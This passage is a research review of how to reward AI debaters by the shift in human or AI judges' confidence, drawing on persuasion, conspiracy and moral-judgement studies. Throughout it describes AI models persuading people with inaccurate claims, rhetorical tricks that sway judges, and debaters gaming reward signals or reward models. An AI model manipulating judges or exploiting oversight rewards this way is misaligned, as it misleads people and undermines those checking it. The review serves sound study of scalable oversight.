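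This approach depends on the judge's final view being better than the earlier ones, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how it might not be. Suppose one argument correctly shows that the judge's view should change, an easy reply seems to refute it, and a full answer to that reply exists but takes far more effort to give. The first copy of the model can predict that the reply will be made and the full answer won't, so it never makes the correct argument. This could easily happen with an unfamiliar moral view. Defending insects' interests might take hours of philosophy and biology, while replying that they are only insects takes a few seconds.

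## How persuasion studies measure attitude change

Rewarding a debater for changing a judge's confidence requires measuring that change. Persuasion researchers routinely measure changes in attitudes, meaning people's favourable or unfavourable positions on an issue. Participants usually mark their positions on a rating scale. In most recent studies, a single AI system argues with a participant with no opponent, so the format is closer to consultancy than to debate. The questions are mostly political.

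### One result in three units

Imagine five people who rate their agreement with a policy at 20, 40, 45, 60 and 85 out of 100. After a conversation they rate it at 30, 48, 55, 66 and 86. A researcher could report this as:

- an average rise of 7 points on the scale
- a rise of 0.29 standard deviations, since the first ratings have a standard deviation of about 24
- a rise of 20 percentage points in support, since three of the five are now above the midpoint instead of two

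The 7 points are an average signed shift, while the 20 percentage points come from counting verdicts and are due entirely to the person who went from 45 to 55.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports one experiment in two of these units. Kalla assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point.

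Standard deviations do not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. If attitudes followed a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.36 standard deviations would move at most 14% of them across any dividing line. Answers to Kalla's yes-or-no question shifted by more than that, perhaps because many participants started close to changing sides.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't make people sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. These doubts matter less for debate training, which is closer to a survey experiment because judges have agreed to listen.

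Standard deviations can also mislead, because they depend on how much participants initially disagreed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In their first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

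Those changes are 1.19 and 1.06 standard deviations, about three times the effect of Kalla's open conversation. But Costello and colleagues had chosen people who were unsure, so the first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 30 points, a fall of 12.1 points would be 0.40 standard deviations. A debater rewarded in standard deviations would therefore get a larger reward for the same change in points if its judges' first ratings were closer together.

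The number of questions also affects how noisy the measurement is. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured the effect of a spoken conversation with GPT-4o on 616 people in Britain, using a single 11-point question about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, averaged three answers, each from 0 to 100. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in credence, the noise in the average of three has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

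Developers could do the same with Mara, as long as all the questions measured the same thing. They could ask whether she agrees that "eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong" and that "there is nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed chicken," reversing her second answer. "I would feel guilty about eating it" wouldn't work, because her answer would depend on how much she cares as well as on her credence. The scale would also have to be fine, because with only "agree" and "disagree" to choose from, Mara would answer "disagree" whether her credence was 0.20 or 0.45.

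### Whether asking first changes the answer

Researchers can measure persuasion without asking for people's initial views. They randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control condition, ask everyone once at the end, and compare the averages. This estimates the average effect on the group but can't show how far any one person moved. Rewarding a debater for the change in a judge's confidence requires an initial answer from the judge, and giving that answer could affect the later one. People might stick to what they said to look consistent, or they might guess what the study is about.

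Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the designs directly in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Across six studies, they found that asking the same people more than once made the estimates much more precise and introduced little to no bias. Many researchers have since cited the paper to justify asking beforehand. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) checked the result in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, running six classic political science experiments on three samples totaling 13,163 American adults. They also found little bias, although effects were slightly smaller when people had answered beforehand.

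If asking judges for their confidence before the debate shrinks every shift by the same proportion, a reward based on the shift still ranks debaters in the same order. But the verdict could change, because a judge who would have gone from 0.40 to 0.51 might stop at 0.49 after committing to the first number. People may also hold more firmly to a stated moral conviction than to an opinion on policy, and these experiments can't rule that out.

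Taking first ratings into account can make estimates much more precise. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment removes 64% of the variance in the final ratings, so a researcher needs little more than a third as many participants for the same precision.

Most of these researchers don't simply subtract the first rating from the final one, because that assumes someone who starts ten points higher would finish ten points higher if nobody tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used their data to estimate how the first rating relates to the final one, and compared people who heard a persuasive case with a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

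Developers could copy this by asking a separate group of judges for two reports, with an unrelated conversation in between. They would then reward a debater for the difference between its judge's final credence and the average second report of control judges with the same prior. In the earlier example of noisy reports, where a fifth of the variance was noise, control judges who first said 0.20 would average 0.26 the second time, so the debater would earn 0.19 for Mara instead of 0.25. Control judges who first said 0.90 would average 0.82, so the debater would lose 0.02 for Ines's fall to 0.80 instead of 0.10. Developers can calculate this baseline before the debate begins, so subtracting it changes the debater's best argument no more than subtracting p0 does.

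### Saying what the researchers want to hear

Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers are hoping for one, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes versions of five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants, some of whom knew what the researchers expected. Knowing this made little difference to their answers. Even offering money for answers that matched the researchers' expectations didn't consistently produce demand effects.

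One possible explanation is that the participants didn't pay enough attention to the instructions to act on them. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, raises this objection, drawing on work by Gaurav Sood. If that explains the result, the result offers little reassurance about judges, who have to pay close attention.

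De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks. The bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. But 0.13 standard deviations is more than a third of the effect of Kalla's open conversation. An effect of that size could explain some of the gap between the open and the quiet persuasion, since people who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them can't change their minds just to oblige.

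A judge in a consultancy knows which way the consultant wants them to move. In a debate, the two sides want opposite things, so a judge who is eager to please has no obvious direction to move in. They might still move too much in order to seem open-minded. That would mostly add noise to the signed shift, but it would raise the reward for movement in every debate.

The judge's beliefs about the debater can also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. When participants thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and used fewer words such as "but" and "however". They assumed that an AI wouldn't change its mind, so arguing seemed pointless. People who argue come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who thought they were talking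 to an AI were easier to persuade.

The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and his co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. Judges who only read a transcript should therefore be less affected than judges who question the debaters. If judges ask questions, developers could change the reward by describing the debaters differently, even when the arguments stay the same.

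### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, they asked people in Britain to rate one of ten policy proposals before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The table shows how far each of these groups moved ratings compared with the control conversation, and how much further the AI models moved them.

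| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

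Much of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied.

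Rewarding debaters for changing judges' confidence would therefore push them to write more. Kenton and colleagues' critic also wrote more on mathematics problems until they capped the length of its responses. A length cap makes sense here too, and would give the opponent a better chance of answering every claim.

The AI's lead looks larger if we count people who changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. This lead of 16.5 percentage points is two to four times the lead on the rating scale, but it covers only the people who had the furthest to move. The lead on the scale also fell from 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes to 3.7 points for people three quarters of the way up.

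Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) surveyed 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that the models they tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### The same average from different changes

Two treatments can change average belief by similar amounts but affect individuals differently. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it moved average belief by similar amounts. But 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the theory more often produced small changes.

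Ten judges who each move by 0.12 have the same average shift as ten judges of whom three move by 0.40 and seven don't move. The shift reward is therefore the same for both groups, but the verdict reward can differ. If all the judges started at 0.45, the small changes would win ten verdicts and the large ones three. If they all started at 0.20, the small changes would win none and the large ones would still win three. So the verdict reward favours arguments that move every judge a little when the judges are nearly undecided, and arguments that move a few judges a lot when they are sceptical.

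Costello and colleagues had no control group, because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who talked about something else. After the model had argued for a theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. A consultant rewarded straight after its own speech would have been credited with a 13.6-point change that the rebuttal then reversed. This is a good reason to record p1 only after the opponent has answered, though part of the fall probably came from learning about the deception.

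### How long the change lasts

In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether attitude change lasts. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its immediate effect on attitudes remained.

Attitude change also fades with time. In their comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The lasting effect also suggests that participants weren't merely trying to please the researchers.

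Forgetting increases the number of judges a delayed reward needs. If about 14% of a shift survives, Mara's 0.25 shrinks to 0.035. With noise of 0.10 in each of a judge's two reports, developers would need more than 60 judges to distinguish a shift of 0.035 from zero with 95% confidence, but only two for a shift of 0.25. Real changes of mind in the intervening months would raise the number further. Developers could use delayed reports to check occasionally whether the immediate reward still favours the right arguments, but scoring every debate this way would be very slow.

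### What people do

Some researchers measure behaviour instead of asking for an opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

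Arguments that change attitudes may not change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of eight persuasion strategies on both. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is no evidence of a relationship when there are so few strategies. Providing more information helped to change attitudes but not behaviour.

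Costello and colleagues found a similar split in their last experiment, where participants wrote mock social media posts about their conspiracy theory and said whether they would share them. Claude, Gemini and Grok substantially raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against one. But arguing against a theory had a large effect on what people would post, while arguing for it had little effect.

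For Mara, the obvious behaviour to measure is whether she buys chicken. A reward based on that would be hard to fake, but it would measure the wrong thing, because her shopping depends on how serious the wrong would be and how much she cares, as well as on her credence that eating chicken is wrong. She might come to think it is probably wrong and carry on because her family expects it, or she might give it up at a credence of 0.20 because she doesn't want to take the risk.

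### Studies of moral judgements

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, together with advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. They asked participants for a judgement only after the advice. Participants' judgements leaned towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

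Eighty percent of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but the answers they thought they would have given also leaned towards the advice. This is another reason to record p0 before the debate. If judges misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, the debater would be rewarded for only part of the shift it caused.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recorded moral judgements before and after conversations with a chatbot. First, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale from "not immoral at all" to "extremely immoral". They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued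 for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 participants who returned after two weeks and had scenarios of both kinds.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| None (control) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

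Teng and colleagues describe these effects as large and growing. The effects were large in standard deviations, from 0.7 to 1.6 immediately after the conversation, but the lenient shift was 0.4 of a point on the rating scale. The changes between the second and third ratings were too small to be statistically reliable, so the study shows that the effect lasted for two weeks but not that it grew.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where noisy ratings tend to drift on their own, so drift could account for some of the measured change. The control average stayed flat, but it would do so even with drift, because high and low first ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A developer could avoid the problem by assigning the direction of argument at random.

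The rating scale also measures how wrong an act seems, which Smith called importance, not how likely it seems to be wrong. A participant who is certain that nepotism is a minor wrong would give it a low number, and so might one who suspects that it isn't wrong at all.

Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment. Those answers changed less consistently, and the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks. This should worry anyone who follows Sepielli in treating the judgement that an act is wrong as support for blaming people who do it. A debater could earn a reward on one question about an act and almost none on another meant to measure the same judgement.

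### Training on persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* experiments are the nearest thing to training on a shift reward. In these experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's belief would change. They used it as a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

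This resembles Arcadia Alignment's method of selecting the best of many solutions. The persuading model's parameters stayed the same, so it had less opportunity to find and exploit mistakes in the reward than in reinforcement learning.

For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows how each method affected two open Llama models. It also compares an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one that OpenAI had trained differently.

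| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The gain of 0.26 from imitation is too small to distinguish from zero. With the reward model, a small Llama model shifted people's attitudes by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models from commercial developers gained much less, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

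Accuracy fell further with the combinations of model, instructions and training that Hackenburg and colleagues' data showed to be most persuasive. With these combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. They moved people's attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A better explanation for the drop in accuracy is that models run out of good facts. The persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and a model making that many will start to include doubtful ones. So even a reward that never favours a false claim over a true one can produce more false claims.

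Developers could respond by checking claims separately from the judge's response. Costello and colleagues simply told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory, while its effect when arguing against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0. Because nearly all of these theories were false, the accuracy rule favored the correct side.

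The rule would help less in moral debates, since it covers claims about how chickens live but not claims about how much their suffering matters. It also doesn't stop a debater from misleading people with true statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguments for the conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

### A number for every debate

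Nearly all of the effects above are differences between groups. Researchers can say that the AI moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, but not what any one participant would have answered without the AI. Developers who train debaters, however, need a reward for each debate.

Persuasion studies can easily calculate a score for a single conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) did this by measuring the change in the participant's attitude, counting movement towards the chatbot's side as positive. It had to leave out three conversations in which the participant started at the exact midpoint, because the chatbot had no opposing side to take. Debates with assigned sides don't have this problem, but the score still mixes the effect of the argument with noise and with everything else that happened to the judge.

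If developers assign judges at random, differences between judges favour no argument in the long run, but they make learning slow. If one way of arguing is better than another by one point on average, and individual changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer needs about 3,200 debates with each to estimate the difference with a standard error of half a point.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 56 elite debaters each had about 18 conversations, and the statistical model estimated no variation in persuasiveness among them. The debaters may have been equally persuasive, but 18 conversations each would probably have been too few to reveal differences between them.

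Because human judges are in short supply, developers can train a reward model on thousands of noisy changes in judges' confidence to predict the average change an argument would produce. They can then score as many arguments as they like. But the debater is now rewarded for the predicted change, so it can gain from the reward model's mistakes as well as from the judges'. The developers would have to keep collecting new debates with people to find out whether high-scoring arguments still persuade them.

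A reward model might also miss what is particular to one judge. This seems to matter little on political issues. In the *Levers* experiments, tailoring the AI's arguments with details such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view added only 0.43 points on average. Moral convictions could be less uniform. Two people may both have a credence of 0.20 that eating chicken is wrong, one because they doubt that chickens suffer and the other because they doubt that the suffering matters. An argument that changes one person's credence may not change the other's.

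## Debates that recorded belief before and after

Michael and colleagues recorded judges' credences throughout their short-story debates, but nearly all of those judges started undecided. Two later experiments used human judges who started out leaning one way. The judges picked an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, both before and after following an AI debate or a consultancy. From these answers and ratings, we can work out which debater each reward would have favoured, and because the questions were factual, we can check whether that debater was right.

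The confidence ratings aren't strictly probabilities, because some judges gave the answer they chose a rating below 40. A judge who thought an answer was that unlikely to be right should have chosen the other one. The calculations below therefore mostly count answers. A debater's verdict reward is the share of judges who end on its side, and its "shift in answers" is that share minus the share who started there. Counting answers misses judges who become more or less sure without switching.

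### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One such claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued their assigned sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

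Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy changed overall accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics.

In these debates, the side arguing for the truth did better on both measures. It won 70% of the verdicts, and the judge's confidence shifted 7 points toward it.

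When Rahman and colleagues combined answers with confidence, they found that 58.6% of mainstream judges' debates moved the judge towards the truth. By subtraction from their figures, only 15.5% took the judge from a wrong answer to a right one. In about 43% of debates, then, the judge moved towards the truth without changing their answer, and comparing verdicts would not have shown the change. The average movement towards the truth was about 15 points in both groups. If confidence in a wrong answer counts as negative, the scale runs from −100 to 100, and 15 points is a credence shift of about 0.075.

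Consultancies separate the two rewards much more sharply. The table is a calculation from the counts that Rahman and colleagues published.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Verdict reward | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's first answer | 225 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| Opposite to the judge's first answer | 223 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| True | 218 | 0.84 | +0.22 |
| False | 230 | 0.63 | +0.23 |

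If a consultant knew the judge's first answer and could choose which side to argue, it would agree with the judge under the verdict reward and disagree under the shift reward. Counting only answers, not confidence, exaggerates the incentive to disagree, because a judge who already agrees with the consultant can only switch away. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, which is hard to reconcile with consultants winning over 60% of the judges who disagreed with them.

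The comparison between true and false positions raises a more serious concern about the shift reward. Honest consultants score much higher than dishonest ones under the verdict reward, but about the same under the shift reward. This is because 62% of the judges who faced an honest consultant already had the right answer, while only 39% of those who faced a dishonest one already had the wrong answer, so dishonest consultants had a larger share of their judges left to persuade.

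Honest consultants were still more persuasive than dishonest ones. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had disagreed with them, compared with 51% for dishonest consultants, and kept 90% of those who had agreed, compared with 81%. So among judges with the same initial view of the consultant's answer, arguing for the true answer earned more under either reward. But a consultant that chose its side without knowing the judge's view would have a reason to choose the truth only under the verdict reward, and only because judges' first answers were right more often than not. Nobody knows whether that is also true of judges' starting views on moral questions.

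### Judges who started with the wrong belief

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them and gave up. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief, which made them more likely to choose the wrong specific statement. The judges then read a debate about the specific statements.

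The researchers usually wrote the general belief into the AI judges' instructions. The table is calculated from the researchers' published accuracy figures for debates.

| Judge | General belief | On the true side before | Verdict reward for the true side | Its shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Right | 0.62 | 0.70 | +0.09 |
| People | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None supplied | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
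| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong, supplied | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | Wrong, supplied | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong, supplied | 0.04 | 0.20 | +0.17 |

Over all 92 human judges, both rewards favour the true side, which won 58% of the verdicts and gained 16 points. Among the 45 judges whose general belief was wrong, the false side won 25 verdicts and the true side 20, so the verdict reward favours the false side. But 13 of these judges had switched to the truth and only two had switched away from it, so the reward for the shift in confidence favours the true side. The true side was in the same position as the debater arguing against factory farming before Mara, except that here we know it was right.

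This group is small, and its gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the debates had confused all 45 judges into guessing, their accuracy would also have risen, from 20% to about 50%. The direction in which judges switched is better evidence that they weren't guessing. Across both groups, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong specific answer (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched away from it. Guessing would have made the two rates equal. After consultancies, the rates were nearly equal, with 16 of 39 judges (41%) switching to the right answer and 18 of 41 (44%) to the wrong one.

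Judges' confidence rose more in consultancies (from 57 to 73) than in debates (from 58 to 68), even though accuracy didn't improve in consultancies. When human judges discussed a debate with each other afterwards, their confidence rose again, from 66 to 71, but their accuracy didn't change.

We can roughly estimate the credence shifts by treating a confidence of 0 as fifty-fifty and 100 as certainty, and assuming that judges with right and wrong answers were equally sure. Average credence in the true statement then rose from 0.32 to 0.46 among people with the wrong general belief, and from 0.56 to 0.63 among those with the right one. When judges start with the wrong belief, the final-credence reward therefore rewards the false side more, as the verdict does, while the signed shift again rewards the true side.

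Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of 216 judges, in 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence after the debate raised this to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. The weights came from the judges' own ratings, uncorrected for overconfidence, and did not reflect how much each judge's confidence had changed.

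The improvement from weighting was two groups out of 72, and weighting made the same difference to the groups' answers before the debate. Weighting is reasonable after a debate, when confident judges were right more often. In a larger sample of debate judges, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. Weighting would be much riskier after a consultancy, where confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

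A third experiment recorded choice and confidence only after the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 369 people one AI debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

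We can't calculate any one judge's shift from this experiment. But Liu and colleagues assigned people to debates without regard to their views, so subtracting their initial views would leave the advantage at about 8.6 points. The shift reward would therefore encourage the tricks as much as the verdict reward does. A typical trick might work less well, because the researchers kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

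### Why AI judges did worse

With no belief supplied, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85% to 79% was just short of statistical significance, but it shows how the two rewards can disagree in the opposite direction from the human case. Rewarding the verdict gives the true side nearly four times as much reward as the false side, because the judge already knew most of the answers, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would think the debate was working well. Rewarding the change in confidence favors the false side, because the debate made the judge less accurate.

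When Carro and colleagues gave the judges a wrong belief, debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards it, so both rewards went to the false side. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth, but still gave the false side four in five verdicts. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and they suspect these instructions conflicted. Some of the change in belief may therefore reflect how each model follows instructions.

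Accuracy can also rise while average credence in the truth stays the same. When the supplied belief was right, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, but its confidence fell from 87 to 82. By the same rough estimate used for people, its average credence in the truth stayed at 0.86.

### Debates on moral questions

The earlier study by Carro and colleagues on debaters' own beliefs comes closest to a moral version of these experiments. To identify those beliefs, they asked each of four models 300 questions five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Each pair of models then argued both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

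OpenAI's o3 was the strongest debater, winning 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the researchers' tests of these differences exclude ties, which occur when the judge prefers the same side of a question regardless of which model defends it. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, only 185 trials were decisive. Six pairs of models each debated 145 questions, for a total of 870 matchups, so if each trial is one matchup, about four in five were ties.

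The judge gave neither a verdict nor a confidence level before the debates, so we can't calculate how much its view changed. We also can't rule out another explanation for the study's main finding, that debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. The four models tended to favour the same norms, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise, and the judge may have shared them. If so, debaters arguing for their own beliefs were often arguing for what the judge already believed.

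Suppose the judge starts with a credence of 0.75 in the debater's own view. Arguing for that view raises the credence to 0.80 and wins the debate, while arguing against it lowers the credence to 0.55 and loses. The verdict reward favours the first case, but the signed shift towards the side argued is 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. This would also explain why a different model rated arguments against the debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Recording the judge's view before the debate would help to decide between the two explanations.

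Other studies have models debate moral dilemmas with no separate judge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because commenters disagreed most about them. Two models each picked one of five verdicts, such as the writer being at fault or nobody being at fault. They then read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds.

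The study counted how often the models changed their verdicts but didn't ask how confident they were. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 0.6% of the dilemmas and Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2%. If each model were rewarded for the number of times the other changed its verdict, GPT-4.1 would earn nearly 70 times as much as Gemini.

A changed verdict isn't always a concession. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 dilemmas, but the two models moved from disagreement to agreement on only 290, so in at least 122 cases Gemini changed its verdict and the debate still ended in disagreement. Counting changes is therefore closer to rewarding movement in any direction than to rewarding the signed shift.

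The format of the debate also affects what counts as a first opinion. In another version, the models took turns, so the second read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1, which had hardly changed its position when both models answered at once, tended to conform when they took turns. Treating the second model's opening verdict as its prior would therefore miss the influence of the first model's verdict.

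In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), an AI model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each speech agreed with a policy, such as strict gun control. This scale would record a change if a debater went from 2 to 3, even though the debater still disagreed with the policy. But the ratings describe the debaters' speeches, not a judge's belief, and the questions are political.

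Researchers can also estimate degrees of belief from repeated verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes averaging a model's verdicts on a dilemma over twelve framings, with +1 for one side and −1 for the other. The averages correlated with a separate graded scale. A developer could do this before and after a debate to estimate how far an AI judge shifted. The method leaves out noncommittal answers, which are hard to identify. In the 91 cases where a human and a Claude Opus model both thought an answer took a side, they always agreed on which side, but they disagreed about whether some other answers took a side at all.

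### Neutrality in AI judges

An AI judge may not be neutral at the start of a moral debate, even on questions that divide people. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected such questions, including moral dilemmas, and gave five models the option of a neutral answer. They compared how often each model answered a question neutrally with how often it declared a tie after a debate. On moral dilemmas, all five were neutral less often as debate judges. The drop was 57 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 for GPT-4o, but only 3 for the smaller of two Llama models.

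The share of debates that ended in a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model was debating, while the smaller Llama did so in 62% to 65%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declared ties least often, was also the judge in the study of debaters' own beliefs. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. Their figures don't quite establish this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties while changing which side it preferred in the other debates.

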